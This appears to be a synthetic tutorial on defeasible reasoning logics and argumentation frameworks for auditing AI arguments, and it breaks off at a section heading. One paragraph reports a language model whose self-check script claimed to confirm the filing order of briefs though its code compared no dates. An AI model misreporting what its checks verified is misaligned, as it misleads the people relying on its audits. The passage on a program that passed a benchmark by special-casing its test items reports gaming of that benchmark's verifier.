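# Defeasible reasoning formalisms for auditing AI arguments about the empirical world

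## What does it take to check an argument that new evidence can overturn?

In defeasible reasoning, the premises give good grounds for a conclusion but don't guarantee it. A doctor who infers pneumonia from a cough and a shadow on an X-ray reasons this way, and so does an engineer who trusts a gauge. Either may have to give up the conclusion after learning more, even if all the premises were true. Philosophers and lawyers have long discussed such arguments, and since about 1980 computer scientists have built formal systems that represent them and compute which conclusions still stand as new information arrives. Default logic, defeasible logic and argumentation frameworks are among the best known.

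AI systems now write arguments about rivers, patients and contracts, and somebody has to check these arguments before anyone acts on them. In mathematics, a program can do nearly all of the checking because a valid proof stays valid when new information is added, which is not true of most arguments about the world.

### A proof that a machine can certify

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows by fixed rules from earlier ones. Anthropic writes in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that the difficulty lies in writing a proof out for such a program, because a proof written for people skips many obvious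 steps and Lean requires all of them.

The next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalized mathematics, certified the result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four grounds. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Rubinstein (2026), reports his own check, in which all 175,187 modules compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, separately written checker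 found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind them.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Rubinstein was drafting a guide for human readers at the same time, and on November 22 it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The certificate does not depend on the guide, but it does depend on one human judgement, that Mathlib's statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Software can compare two formal statements, but only people could settle whether the formal statement matches that meaning.

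### Monotonic and nonmonotonic inference

Nobody will have to reopen that certificate because of something a telescope or a court turns up next year. Deductive logic is *monotonic*: added premises never remove a conclusion. In symbols, write Γ ⊢ φ for "φ follows from the set of premises Γ". Then

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ, for every further set of premises Δ.

Every multiple of four is even, and this number is a multiple of four, so it is even. Nothing else we learn about the number can change that conclusion, and anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

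In a *nonmonotonic* logic, adding premises can remove a conclusion. If Γ |~ φ means that φ follows defeasibly from the premises Γ, then Γ |~ φ can hold while Γ ∪ Δ |~ φ does not, where Δ is the set of added premises. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and so has reason to think that all swans are white. Seeing one black swan in Australia defeats that conclusion, but the original premises remain true because each swan seen earlier was white.

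The logics discussed here distinguish *strict rules*, which have no exceptions, from *defeasible rules*, which normally hold but can be blocked. An ordinary proof checker could handle a defeasible rule if we wrote all its exceptions into it, as in "a sensor that reads high ammonia, and is not faulty, mislabelled, or exposed to cleaning fluid, shows high ammonia". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives two objections to doing this for laws of nature, and both apply equally to sensors. The list would make every rule extremely cumbersome, and it could never be complete, because there are exceptions that nobody has yet met or imagined. Users would also have to establish that every listed exception was absent before drawing any conclusion, which a person who reads a gauge has rarely done.

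Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on the computational study of argument*, quote Pollock's view that "all interesting reasoning outside mathematics involves defeasible steps". His examples are people's everyday assumptions that things are as they look, that most cases resemble those observed so far, and that a fact which held a moment ago still holds. An AI report that cites a measurement relies on all three assumptions.

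### Three ways to attack an argument

An objection can challenge an argument's conclusion, one of its steps, or one of its premises, and what one should believe afterwards depends on which it challenges.

To *rebut* an argument is to give a reason against its conclusion. Pollock continues the swan story with an ornithologist called Herbert, who reports that not all swans are white. Herbert could be mistaken, so his report doesn't prove the conclusion false, but it is a reason to deny it. When both arguments are defeasible, each rebuts the other, so the white swans also count against Herbert's claim.

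To *undercut* an argument is to give a reason why its premises, in the circumstances, do not support its conclusion. Pollock's favourite example was an object that looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. If one learns that a red lamp is shining on the object, its appearance no longer supports that belief. The lamp is not evidence that the object is some other colour, since a red object would look red under it too. Undercutting works in only one direction, because the object's red appearance is not an argument about the lamp.

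To *undermine* an argument is to attack one of its premises, for example by showing that the object never looked red and that the witness was describing a different one. Pollock did not treat this as a separate kind of attack. In OSCAR, the automated reasoner he built, an objection can rebut a premise held with less than full strength, but according to its *MANUAL Chapter 3*, undercutting makes no sense for premises because they contain no reasoning step to undercut. The separate name is useful for AI output because a language model can invent a measurement or misreport a source, and an argument built on that premise then fails even if the reasoning that follows is good.

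Only defeasible steps can be rebutted or undercut. Nobody can rationally accept the premises of a strict step and reject its conclusion, so critics of a Lean proof can dispute only its axioms and how its statement is interpreted.

An attack succeeds, and is called a *defeat*, if it still holds after accounting for preferences between the arguments, such as a preference for the better-informed of two experts. An attacking argument can itself be attacked. If a trustworthy colleague says that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's testimony no longer counts and the belief about white swans is acceptable again. This recovery is called *reinstatement*, and much of the technical work in the field concerns exactly when it should happen.

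### Where these ideas come from

The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. L. A. Hart observed at a meeting in 1949 that a contract can meet the standard definition and still fail because of special conditions. Stephen Toulmin built on this in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), where he separated the warrant that licenses a step from the rebuttals that can block it. AI researchers reached the idea independently, because a program that plans ahead must assume that most things stay the same when something happens. Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980 was one of several attempts to formalize this assumption. Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting in 1970 and worked out a formal theory in 1979, but did not publish it until 1987. According to Prakken and Horty, he knew nothing of AI and did not think anyone would be interested.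 In 1995, Phan Minh Dung set aside the inner structure of arguments and kept only the arguments and the attacks between them. He proved that Pollock's 1987 method of finding the surviving arguments matches one of his own, the grounded semantics, as long as no argument defeats itself.

### The dead fish

Suppose fish have died in a river downstream from a factory, and an AI system asked to explain the deaths reports that the factory's discharge killed them. Four arguments then come in, one after another.

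- A: a sensor in the river read high ammonia, so the discharge killed the fish.
- B: the sensor was overdue for calibration, so its reading is no basis for A.
- C: the sensor passed a check that morning, so being overdue does not show that it was unreliable.
- D: a witness saw dead fish the day before the discharge, so the discharge was not the cause.

While A is the only argument, the report's conclusion stands. Once B is added, it undercuts A, and the conclusion no longer stands. The correct verdict is then that the report has not shown that the discharge killed the fish. An auditor who instead wrote "the discharge did not kill the fish" would be treating an undercutter as a rebuttal, because an overdue calibration is not evidence that the water was clean.

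C undercuts B, which reinstates A and its conclusion, although nobody has taken a new measurement of the river. C is itself defeasible because it depends on the assumption that a sensor that worked in the morning was still working when it took the reading.

D argues for the opposite conclusion without questioning the sensor, so A and D rebut each other. Neither has any other undefeated attacker, so they are deadlocked unless there is a reason to prefer the instrument to the witness. Pollock considers a case with the same structure, in which two equally reliable people enter a windowless room and one says it is raining while the other says it is not. He concludes that we should believe neither. Other semantics (rules for deciding which arguments are acceptable) let a reasoner accept either A or D, but not both.

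The order in which evidence arrives does not change the final verdict, but it does change the verdicts an auditor would reach along the way. If the witness had come forward before anyone found the record of the morning calibration check, the auditor would have had only A, B and D. B defeats A, the only argument opposing D, so the auditor would have accepted D's conclusion that the discharge was not the cause. Once the calibration record is found, C defeats B, which reinstates A, and D no longer stands, even though the record mentions neither the witness nor the fish. A program that recomputes the whole graph will detect this change, which people are likely to miss if they read the four arguments as a list of points for and against.

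Argument A also combines three inferences between the sensor reading and the cause of death: that the ammonia really was high, that it came from the discharge, and that it killed the fish. B bears only on the first. The last is an inference to the best explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes from defeasible reasoning in the narrow sense, on the ground that its formal study remains rudimentary. A logic can represent this inference as a defeasible rule, "high ammonia normally explains dead fish", and track what blocks it. But a biologist has to judge whether ammonia explains these particular deaths better than warm water with too little oxygen.

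### The three steps of an audit

To audit an AI's argument is to check three things.

1. Representation. Do the rules, premises and attacks given to the program match what the AI's text argues?
2. Premises and known objections. Are the premises true, or at least well supported, and has every objection that is already known been entered?
3. Status. Given all that, does the conclusion stand?

The logics automate only the third step. They take the arguments and attacks as input, and their verdict is only as reliable as that input. If someone enters B as a rebuttal of A, the program will also count A as attacking B and report a tie, when it should report that A is defeated. If the sensor never gave the reading and no one has checked the log, the program will still treat A as well founded. It also won't report that D is missing if nobody has spoken to the witness.

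Checking the Riemann proof involved the same three steps, but the work was divided differently. The representation was a single formal statement, which specialists had examined before the proof existed, and the premises were three axioms. Nobody had to collect outside objections, because in a monotonic logic none could have changed the result. Most of the work was checking 17 million lines of inference, which a machine does well. In the river case, evaluating the four arguments takes almost no time, and most of the work goes into the calibration log, the witness and the wording of the report.

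Bowers and Ludäscher compare the two kinds of checking in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*. They first had Claude show that 474,397,531 is prime, pressing it for stronger evidence until it produced a proof that Lean could check. They then asked a language model whether Deborah Laufer, who tests whether hotels comply with disability law, could sue a hotel where she never meant to stay. The model extracted 40 arguments from 164 pages of briefs to the US Supreme Court, with 52 attacks and 40 support relations between them. In their view, mathematics has a definitive endpoint, whereas the legal exercise ends in a judgement about how coherent and how contested a position is.

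The model wrote a script to check its own graph, and the script confirmed that every attack and every support joined two arguments in the file. The script also reported that the attacks respected the order in which the parties had filed their briefs, but the printed code compares no dates and would have reported the same for any order. Even a correct script of this kind would leave the first two steps of the audit undone, and the model's output included a caveat that legal accuracy needed an expert. The third step is doubtful as well. When asked which arguments survive all attacks, the model gave the one with the most attackers, five, and counted 19 arguments against Laufer's right to sue and 21 in favour. Such a count does not settle which arguments are acceptable, since B alone would defeat ten arguments against the factory if all ten relied on the same sensor.

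## How do default logic and defeasible logic represent such an argument?

Before a program can evaluate the fish report in either logic, someone has to break arguments A to D into facts, such as the sensor's reading, and rules that lead from those facts to conclusions. In default logic, whoever writes a rule includes the conditions that would block it, whereas in defeasible logic, exceptions come from other rules that support the opposite conclusion.

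In the example, four letters stand for evidence: r (the sensor read high ammonia), o (the sensor was overdue for calibration), p (the sensor passed a check that morning) and w (a witness saw dead fish the day before the discharge). Two stand for possible conclusions: u (the sensor was unreliable) and k (the discharge killed the fish). The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

### Defaults and extensions

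Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, describes conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. A default has the form

A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C

where A is the prerequisite, B₁ to Bₙ are the justifications and C is the consequent. Someone who believes A, and whose beliefs are consistent with each justification, may conclude C. A *default theory* is a pair (D, W), in which D is a set of defaults and W is a set of facts that the theory treats as certain. The fish report needs three defaults:

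- Reading: r : k ∧ ¬u / k
- Overdue: o : u ∧ ¬p / u
- Witness: w : ¬k / ¬k

The Reading default lets us conclude from a high reading that the discharge killed the fish, as long as that conclusion and the sensor's reliability are each consistent with what we believe. We don't have to prove that the sensor was reliable.

But consistent with which beliefs? Checking against W alone would not do, because applying one default can contradict the justification of another. Reiter's solution was to check against the finished set of beliefs, which makes the definition circular in a controlled way. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, state it as follows. Let Cn(U) be everything that follows from U by ordinary deduction. For any set of formulas S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set U such that

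1. W ⊆ U,
2. Cn(U) = U,
3. if A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C is in D, A is in U, and none of ¬B₁, …, ¬Bₙ follows from S, then C is in U.

A set E is an *extension* of (D, W) if and only if E = Γ(E).

To test whether a guessed complete set of beliefs is an extension, we use the guess only to decide which defaults have consistent justifications. We then treat those defaults as ordinary inference rules and derive from the facts everything that these rules and deduction allow. The guess is an extension if the result matches it exactly.

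Starting again from the facts keeps out beliefs that cohere with the others but have no support. Suppose the only fact is r, and someone guesses that the sensor gave a high reading and was unreliable. This guess contradicts no fact, and it violates no default, because u blocks the Reading default. But nothing in the theory supports u. When we start again from r, we derive only what follows from r, which does not include u, so the guess is not an extension.

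### The fish report in default logic

*A tutorial on default reasoning* (Antoniou, 1998) gives an equivalent procedure that is easier to follow by hand. It applies the defaults one at a time and keeps two lists, one of the beliefs reached so far and one of the negations of the justifications used, which must never become beliefs. A run yields an extension if every applicable default has been used and no formula on the second list is among the beliefs.

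With W = {r}, only the Reading default applies, and the single extension contains k.

Let W = {r, o}. If we apply the Reading default first, we conclude k and commit ourselves to never believing that the sensor was unreliable. But the Overdue default still applies, and its consequent is u, so the run fails. If we apply the Overdue default first, u blocks the Reading default and the run ends successfully. The only extension therefore contains u but neither k nor ¬k, which is the result an undercutter should produce.

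When W = {r, o, p}, p contradicts the justification of the Overdue default, so only the Reading default applies and the single extension again contains k.

Adding w gives two extensions. If we apply the Reading default first, the extension contains k, which blocks the Witness default. If we apply the Witness default first, the extension contains ¬k, which blocks the Reading default. A credulous reasoner can accept either k or ¬k, whereas a skeptical reasoner accepts neither. Antoniou recommends skeptical acceptance when someone needs definite advice, such as whether a regulation applies, and credulous acceptance for tasks such as preparing a court case, where a lawyer wants to know whether a claim can be supported at all. An auditor who must decide whether to act on the report usually needs definite advice.

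Nothing in the theory can attack a fact in W, so an auditor who suspects that the AI invented the reading has to delete r or replace it with a default, such as "if the report cites a log entry, then normally the sensor gave that reading". Contradictory facts cause a worse problem. Brewka and colleagues note that if W is inconsistent, the theory has a single extension containing every formula in the language. A report that listed two incompatible measurements as facts would therefore appear to support any conclusion.

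### Why a theory can have several extensions or none

A default is *normal* if its justification is the same as its consequent, as in the Witness default. It is *semi-normal* if its justification is the consequent plus a further condition, as in the Reading and Overdue defaults.

Reiter proved that a theory with only normal defaults always has at least one extension. Antoniou's two lists show why. Applying a normal default adds its justification to the beliefs. A later default can be applied only if its consequent is consistent with those beliefs, and so with every justification used earlier. No run can therefore fail, and applying defaults until no more can be applied produces an extension. A theory may still have several extensions, because applying one default can block another.

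Normal defaults cannot express every exception, though. Antoniou gives the example of Bill, a high-school dropout. Dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, so two normal defaults lead to the conclusion that Bill has a job. Adding "not a dropout" to the justification of the employment default blocks this conclusion and makes the default semi-normal. Adding it to the prerequisite instead would be a mistake, because we would then have to prove that someone is not a dropout before concluding that they have a job.

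A theory with semi-normal defaults is not guaranteed to have an extension. Suppose we normally trust a witness unless we trust somebody who accuses that witness of lying. Bo accuses Ann, Cy accuses Bo, and Ann accuses Cy. If we trust only Ann, then we do not trust Cy, so nothing blocks our trust in Bo, who says that Ann is lying. Trusting only Bo or only Cy fails in the same way, and trusting two or three of them also fails, so the theory has no extension. The fish theory avoids this problem because its exceptions run in one direction, from the check to the sensor's reliability to the cause of death.

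Antoniou reports two views of such cases. One is that the user has written nonsense and should correct it, as a programmer corrects a bug. The other is that a logic should tolerate faults, because information from different sources can each be sensible alone and still cause problems when combined. The second view fits AI reports better, since they combine many sources. Skeptical acceptance means membership in every extension, so if there are no extensions, every statement is skeptically accepted. An auditing program should therefore confirm that an extension exists before it reports a conclusion as accepted.

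Reiter's default logic also allows conclusions to rest on justifications that conflict with each other. Antoniou takes an example from David Poole in which a robot's arm is usable unless it is broken, and we know that one of its two arms is broken but not which. Reiter's logic gives one extension, in which both arms are usable, because it checks separately whether each arm can be assumed unbroken. An AI report that relied on two sensors, one of them known to be faulty, could pass an audit in the same way. Constrained default logic, a variant by Torsten Schaub, requires all the assumptions to be consistent together and yields two extensions with one usable arm in each. This requirement is not always better, since a traveller who packs a sweater in case of bad weather and a swimsuit in case of good weather reasons sensibly from assumptions that cannot both be true. Whoever sets up the audit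 has to decide whether the assumptions in a given case must be consistent together.

### Giving some defaults priority

An auditor may have grounds for trusting the instrument more than the witness. *Prioritized default logic* adds an ordering of defaults, written δ < δ′ when δ′ is the stronger. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, lists specificity, reliability, authority and our own reasoning as sources of such an ordering. He calls a set of defaults a scenario. A default is binding in a scenario if its premise follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions, these do not contradict its own conclusion, and no stronger default whose premise also holds supports the contrary. An acceptable scenario consists of exactly its binding defaults, which must all trace back to the facts. Once we rank the Reading default above the Witness default, the fish report has one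 extension, which contains k.

Horty also lets a default exclude another by name. The statement Out(δ) means that the default δ is excluded, so it gives no reason for anything. In his example, an object looks red to someone who has taken a drug that makes everything look red, and who then takes an antidote. The drug excludes the default from "looks red" to "is red", and the antidote excludes the default about the drug. B and C are related in the same way. B becomes "if the sensor is overdue, the Reading default is excluded", and C becomes "if the sensor passed a check, B's default is excluded".

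In the three original defaults, p blocks the Overdue default directly, so C has no default of its own to attack. If the technician turned out to have checked a different sensor, someone would have to rewrite the Overdue default or add a second version of it. Horty's system improves on this because the new objection is just one more default, which excludes C's default.

Defaults can also set the ordering itself, as in "instruments normally outrank witnesses". This adds flexibility, but it can leave a theory with no extension. Antoniou describes a system by Gerhard Brewka in which this happens when two normal defaults each recommend that the other take precedence. Horty allows a weaker default to exclude a stronger one, but Pollock did not. In the river case, this difference would determine whether a note in an unreliable maintenance file can remove a precise instrument from consideration.

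### Defeasible logic and its proof tags

Donald Nute designed defeasible logic in the late 1980s so that programs could run it easily. The version that Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, present has five ingredients:

- facts, such as "Tweety is an emu";
- strict rules, written →, such as "emus are birds";
- defeasible rules, written ⇒, such as "birds typically fly";
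- defeaters, written ⤳, such as "a heavy animal might not fly", which can block a conclusion but never establish one;
- a superiority relation, written >, which settles which of two rules with opposite conclusions prevails.

Defeasible logic produces a single list of tagged conclusions rather than extensions in Reiter's sense. The tag +Δq means that q follows from facts and strict rules alone, and +∂q means that q is defeasibly provable. The tags −Δq and −∂q mean that there is a proof that q is *not* provable in the corresponding way. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* explains that a negative tag requires a constructive proof covering every possible way of deriving q, so a failed search is not enough.

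Write ∼q for the opposite of q. A derivation may add +∂q if it already contains +Δq, or if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q applies, which means that the derivation already contains +∂a for each of its premises a.
2. The derivation contains −Δ∼q, so the opposite is not a matter of strict proof.
3. Every rule s for ∼q, defeaters included, fails in one of two ways. Either the derivation contains −∂a for some premise a of s, or some applicable strict or defeasible rule t for q is superior to s.

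The rule t that counters an attack need not be the rule that first supported q. This is called *team defeat*, and Antoniou and colleagues illustrate it with the platypus. Being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to class it as a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons not to. Suppose that being a monotreme outranks laying eggs and that having fur outranks having a bill. Neither reason for "mammal" outranks both opposing reasons, but each opposing reason is outranked by one of them, so "mammal" is provable. Not every defeasible logic works this way. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) describes a family of defeasible logics that share strict reasoning but differ in their rules for defeasible proof, including how far an unresolved conflict spreads.

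For the fish report, take r, o, p and w as facts and add five defeasible rules:

- Trust: ⇒ ¬u (a sensor is normally reliable)
- Overdue: o ⇒ u
- Check: p ⇒ ¬u
- Reading: r, ¬u ⇒ k
- Witness: w ⇒ ¬k

Let Overdue > Trust and Check > Overdue. If we also rank Reading above Witness, the proof of k is short:

1. +Δr, +Δo, +Δp and +Δw, because all four are facts. The same four therefore carry +∂.
2. −Δu and −Δ¬k, because no fact or strict rule yields either.
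3. +∂¬u, by Check. The only rule for u is Overdue, and Check is superior to it.
4. +∂k, by Reading. The only rule for ¬k is Witness, and Reading is superior to it.

Without the ranking of Reading above Witness, the last step fails. Each of the two rules applies and neither is superior, so the logic yields −∂k and −∂¬k. The two formalisms give these results as the evidence changes, with no priority between the reading and the witness:

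| Facts | Default logic | Defeasible logic |
|---|---|---|
| r | one extension, with k | +∂k |
| r, o | one extension, with neither k nor ¬k | −∂k, −∂¬k |
| r, o, p | one extension, with k | +∂k |
| r, o, w | one extension, with ¬k | +∂¬k |
| r, o, p, w | two extensions, one with k and one with ¬k | −∂k, −∂¬k |

The tags are the same for {r, o} and {r, o, p, w}, although the report has lost its only support with the first set and two good arguments are deadlocked with the second. An auditor deciding whether to recalibrate the sensor or interview the witness again needs the proof as well as the tags. The proof shows whether the Reading rule failed because a premise was missing or because a rival was equally strong.

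The choice of arrow also matters. C's conclusion is only that being overdue does not show the sensor to be unreliable, so someone might enter the Check rule as a defeater, p ⤳ ¬u. A defeater can block the proof of u, but it can't serve as the rule t that counters an attack. ¬u therefore stays unprovable, the Reading rule lacks a premise, and k can't be proved even before the witness comes forward. Antoniou and colleagues intend this behaviour because they find it counterintuitive for defeaters to help establish anything. Still, two people who agreed about every fact in the river case could get opposite answers about whether C rescues the report, because one used ⇒ and the other ⤳.

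Faulty input does less damage in defeasible logic than in default logic. Antoniou and colleagues prove that if the superiority relation has no cycles, a statement and its negation can both get +∂ only if both already follow from the facts and strict rules. Even then, the contradiction doesn't make every other statement provable, because conclusions come only from rules. A circular argument can leave a statement with neither +∂ nor −∂. From the single rule p ⇒ p, the logic derives −Δp, since no fact or strict rule yields p, but it derives neither +∂p nor −∂p, because it does not detect loops. A program that reports only the ∂ tags would omit such a claim, so the auditor should also ask for a list of statements that have neither tag.

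Researchers now use these tags to grade language models. In *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026), a model receives a small theory built from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do, and an observation that contradicts one of the theory's predictions. The model must add an exception that withdraws that prediction and keeps all the others. A verifier recomputes the conclusions after the edit, so any repair with the right consequences earns credit. To test the verifier, the researchers gave it a deliberately overbroad exception on 36 revision tasks. In 34 of them, the exception removed predictions that should have survived, and the verifier rejected all 34. But a simple program passed every task by making an exception for only the observed case. In the river case, the equivalent would be a rule that this sensor was wrong on this day, which would remove the conflict without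 explaining it. Cooper and colleagues are developing tasks in which the exception must also cover other relevant cases, and they note that a verified answer is correct only relative to the theory supplied.

### Defeasible logic programming

Defeasible logic compares rules two at a time, whereas Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari's defeasible logic programming (DeLP) compares whole arguments. *Defeasible Logic Programming* defines an argument for a conclusion as a minimal set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, yields the conclusion without contradiction.

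This matters when two claims conflict only through their consequences. Suppose one document dates the fish deaths to Monday and another to Wednesday. Strict rules imply that fish that died on Monday were dead by Tuesday and that fish that died on Wednesday were not. García and Simari show that defeasible logic accepts both claims when the rules have this form, because no rule concludes "not Monday" or "not Wednesday". DeLP applies the strict rules, derives a contradiction, and leaves both claims undecided.

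A counter-argument is a *proper defeater* if it is better than the part it attacks, and a *blocking defeater* if neither is better. By default, DeLP prefers the more specific argument, the one that uses more information or reaches its conclusion more directly. The programmer can replace specificity with explicit priorities, or use them only where specificity doesn't decide. García and Simari see specificity as an advantage over Reiter's logic. For example, suppose that molluscs normally have shells, cephalopods are molluscs, and cephalopods normally have no shells. For a cephalopod called Fred, the corresponding normal defaults give two extensions, one with a shell and one without, unless someone adds the exception to the default about molluscs. DeLP prefers the argument that Fred has no shell, without needing an explicit priority, because that argument follows more directly from his being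 a cephalopod.

To answer a query, DeLP builds a *dialectical tree*. The argument for the queried conclusion is the root, its defeaters are the root's children, their defeaters come next, and so on. A node with no defeaters is undefeated. Any other node is undefeated only if all its children are defeated. If we use DeLP's extension for assumptions, so that A can rest on the assumption that nothing shows the sensor to be unreliable, the tree for k is:

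- A, the reading: defeated
  - B, the overdue calibration: defeated
    - C, the morning check: undefeated
  - D, the witness: undefeated

C defeats B because an argument from "overdue but checked" is more specific than one from "overdue". D still defeats A, so A fails. The tree for ¬k also fails because A blocks D, so DeLP's answer to the query is "undecided". The other possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unknown", which is the answer for a statement that does not occur in the program. If we prefer the reading to the witness, D no longer defeats A, the tree loses that branch, and the answer becomes "yes".

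Several restrictions keep the trees finite and fair. An argument may not reappear further down the same line of dispute, and the arguments on one side of a line must be consistent with one another. Only a proper defeater can counter a blocking defeater. García and Simari illustrate this last restriction with a tiger that is also a baby and a pet. Being a tiger is a reason to think it dangerous, and being a baby and being a pet are separate reasons to think it is not. Without the restriction, the pet argument could block the tiger argument, and the baby argument would then succeed only because there were two arguments against one.

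### Beliefs, proofs and trees

Default logic gives an auditor one or more sets of beliefs, called extensions. They show which positions the evidence permits, and in diagnosis each can represent a possible fault, but they don't show how objections were resolved. Each extension is infinite, but Reiter proved that it consists of everything that follows deductively from W together with the conclusions of the defaults that apply in it, so a program can print those defaults instead. For the extension with k in the full river case, the program would print only the Reading default. The printout would not show that the morning check had countered an objection, or that only an arbitrary choice between extensions had excluded the witness's account.

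A tagged proof accounts for every opposing rule in the theory, and a short program can check it line by line, much as Lean checks a theorem. The work of producing one grows in proportion to the size of the theory, according to *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*. However, the proof lists rules rather than arguments, so a reader has to reconstruct the arguments on each side.

DeLP's tree sets out that dispute as a biologist or lawyer would conduct it, with each objection beneath the claim it attacks and each reply beneath the objection. An expert who has never seen a proof tag can look at the node for C and ask whether a morning check is evidence about an afternoon reading. The auditor should ask for the complete tree, because García and Simari's procedure saves time by no longer examining the objections to an argument once it finds one that succeeds. If it reached the witness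 first, it would report that A is defeated and never display the overdue calibration, which the factory's lawyers would raise.

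## How do argumentation frameworks decide which arguments survive?

A DeLP tree evaluates one query at a time, starting from the argument for the queried conclusion. An *argumentation framework* evaluates all the arguments in a dispute together and needs only a list of the arguments and a list of the attacks between them. Dung (1995) introduced these frameworks in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The arguments still have premises and steps, as the survey *Rationality Postulates* stresses, but the evaluation does not use them.

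### Sets of arguments that can stand together

Formally, a framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each meaning that X attacks Y. In the river case, AR consists of the sensor reading (A), the overdue calibration (B), the morning check (C) and the witness (D). The attacks are (B, A), (C, B), (A, D) and (D, A).

Four arguments have 16 subsets, counting the empty set ∅. Dung's definitions narrow these down.

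- A set is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks a member. Eight of the 16 sets qualify, among them {B, D}.
- A set *defends* an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some member of the set attacks Y. A conflict-free set is *admissible* if it defends all its members. Five sets qualify: ∅, {C}, {D}, {A, C} and {C, D}. The set {B, D} fails because C attacks B and neither B nor D attacks C.
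- An admissible set is a *complete extension* if it contains every argument it defends. This leaves {C}, {A, C} and {C, D}. Nothing attacks C, so every set defends it, and ∅ and {D} drop out because they lack it.

The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. In the river case, the grounded extension is {C}, while {A, C} and {C, D} are both preferred and stable.

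### Computing the grounded extension

Listing subsets soon becomes impractical, but there is a direct way to find the grounded extension. Dung defines a *characteristic function* F, which takes a set S and returns every argument that S defends:

F(S) = {X ∈ AR : S defends X}

The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, meaning the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework we can start from the empty set and apply F until nothing changes. With only A, B and C in the graph:

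1. F(∅) = {C}, because nothing attacks C.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks B, the only attacker of A.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the iteration stops.

The first round collects the unattacked arguments, and each later round adds the arguments that those already collected defend. No round removes an argument, because a set that defends an argument still defends it after growing. The function F, which maps a set to the arguments it defends, is therefore monotonic for a fixed graph. However, a new argument changes the graph and can shrink the final set.

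Adding D shrinks the grounded extension from {A, C} to {C}. F(∅) is still {C}, but F({C}) is now also {C}, because C attacks neither D nor A and so cannot defend either against the other. The set {A, C} is still a fixed point, but only because A helps to defend itself by attacking D. Taking the least fixed point excludes arguments that rely on this kind of self-defence.

*Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025) also describes the semantics with labels. An argument is *in* if and only if all its attackers are *out*, and *out* if and only if at least one attacker is *in*. Any other argument is *undecided*. The grounded labelling has as few arguments *in* as these rules allow, a preferred labelling has a maximal set of arguments *in*, and a stable labelling leaves none *undecided*. The results for the river case follow.

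| Arguments in the graph | Grounded extension | Preferred and stable extensions | Grounded label of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} | in |
| A, B | {B} | {B} | out |
| A, B, C | {A, C} | {A, C} | in |
| A, B, D | {B, D} | {B, D} | out |
| A, B, C, D | {C} | {A, C} and {C, D} | undecided |
| A, B, C, D, with D preferred to A | {C, D} | {C, D} | out |
| A, B, C, D, with A preferred to D | {A, C} | {A, C} | in |

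The labels distinguish two situations that have the same tags in defeasible logic. A is out when nothing counters the objection that calibration is overdue, and undecided when the reading and the witness conflict and neither prevails.

Undecided arguments also affect other arguments. Suppose the AI's report also contains an argument E that the authorities should close the factory's outfall, and D attacks E because a harmless outfall need not be closed. Under grounded semantics, E is undecided because D is undecided. If D were out, E would be in. Prakken mentions the name "zombie arguments" for arguments like D, which are not accepted but can still block others. An auditor who deletes every argument that is not accepted will therefore get wrong answers about the rest.

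### Cycles

Dung proves that a framework has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, if it contains no infinite chain of arguments in which each one is attacked by the next. A finite graph contains such a chain only if its attacks form a cycle. The attacks among A, B and C don't, so nobody has to choose a semantics for them. The choice matters once D and A attack each other, and experts disagree about which semantics to use.

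Every framework has one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, and every preferred extension contains the grounded one. Every stable extension is preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension. An example is the framework for Ann, Bo and Cy, the three witnesses who each accuse the next of lying, with Cy accusing Ann. Its only preferred extension is empty, and it has no stable extension, just as the witnesses' default theory had no extension.

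Adding these three witnesses to the river graph leaves the whole graph with no stable extensions, even if their dispute is unrelated to the fish. A stable extension has to contain or attack every argument, and no set can do this for Ann, Bo and Cy. The preferred extensions are still {A, C} and {C, D}. Dung argues that a missing stable extension doesn't necessarily mean the input is faulty. His counterexample is the problem of pairing people so that no two would rather be with each other than with their partners. If three people are in a love triangle, no pairing of them is stable. The description of the triangle contains no error, and a couple elsewhere in the group who love each other can still marry.

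### Building the graph with ASPIC+

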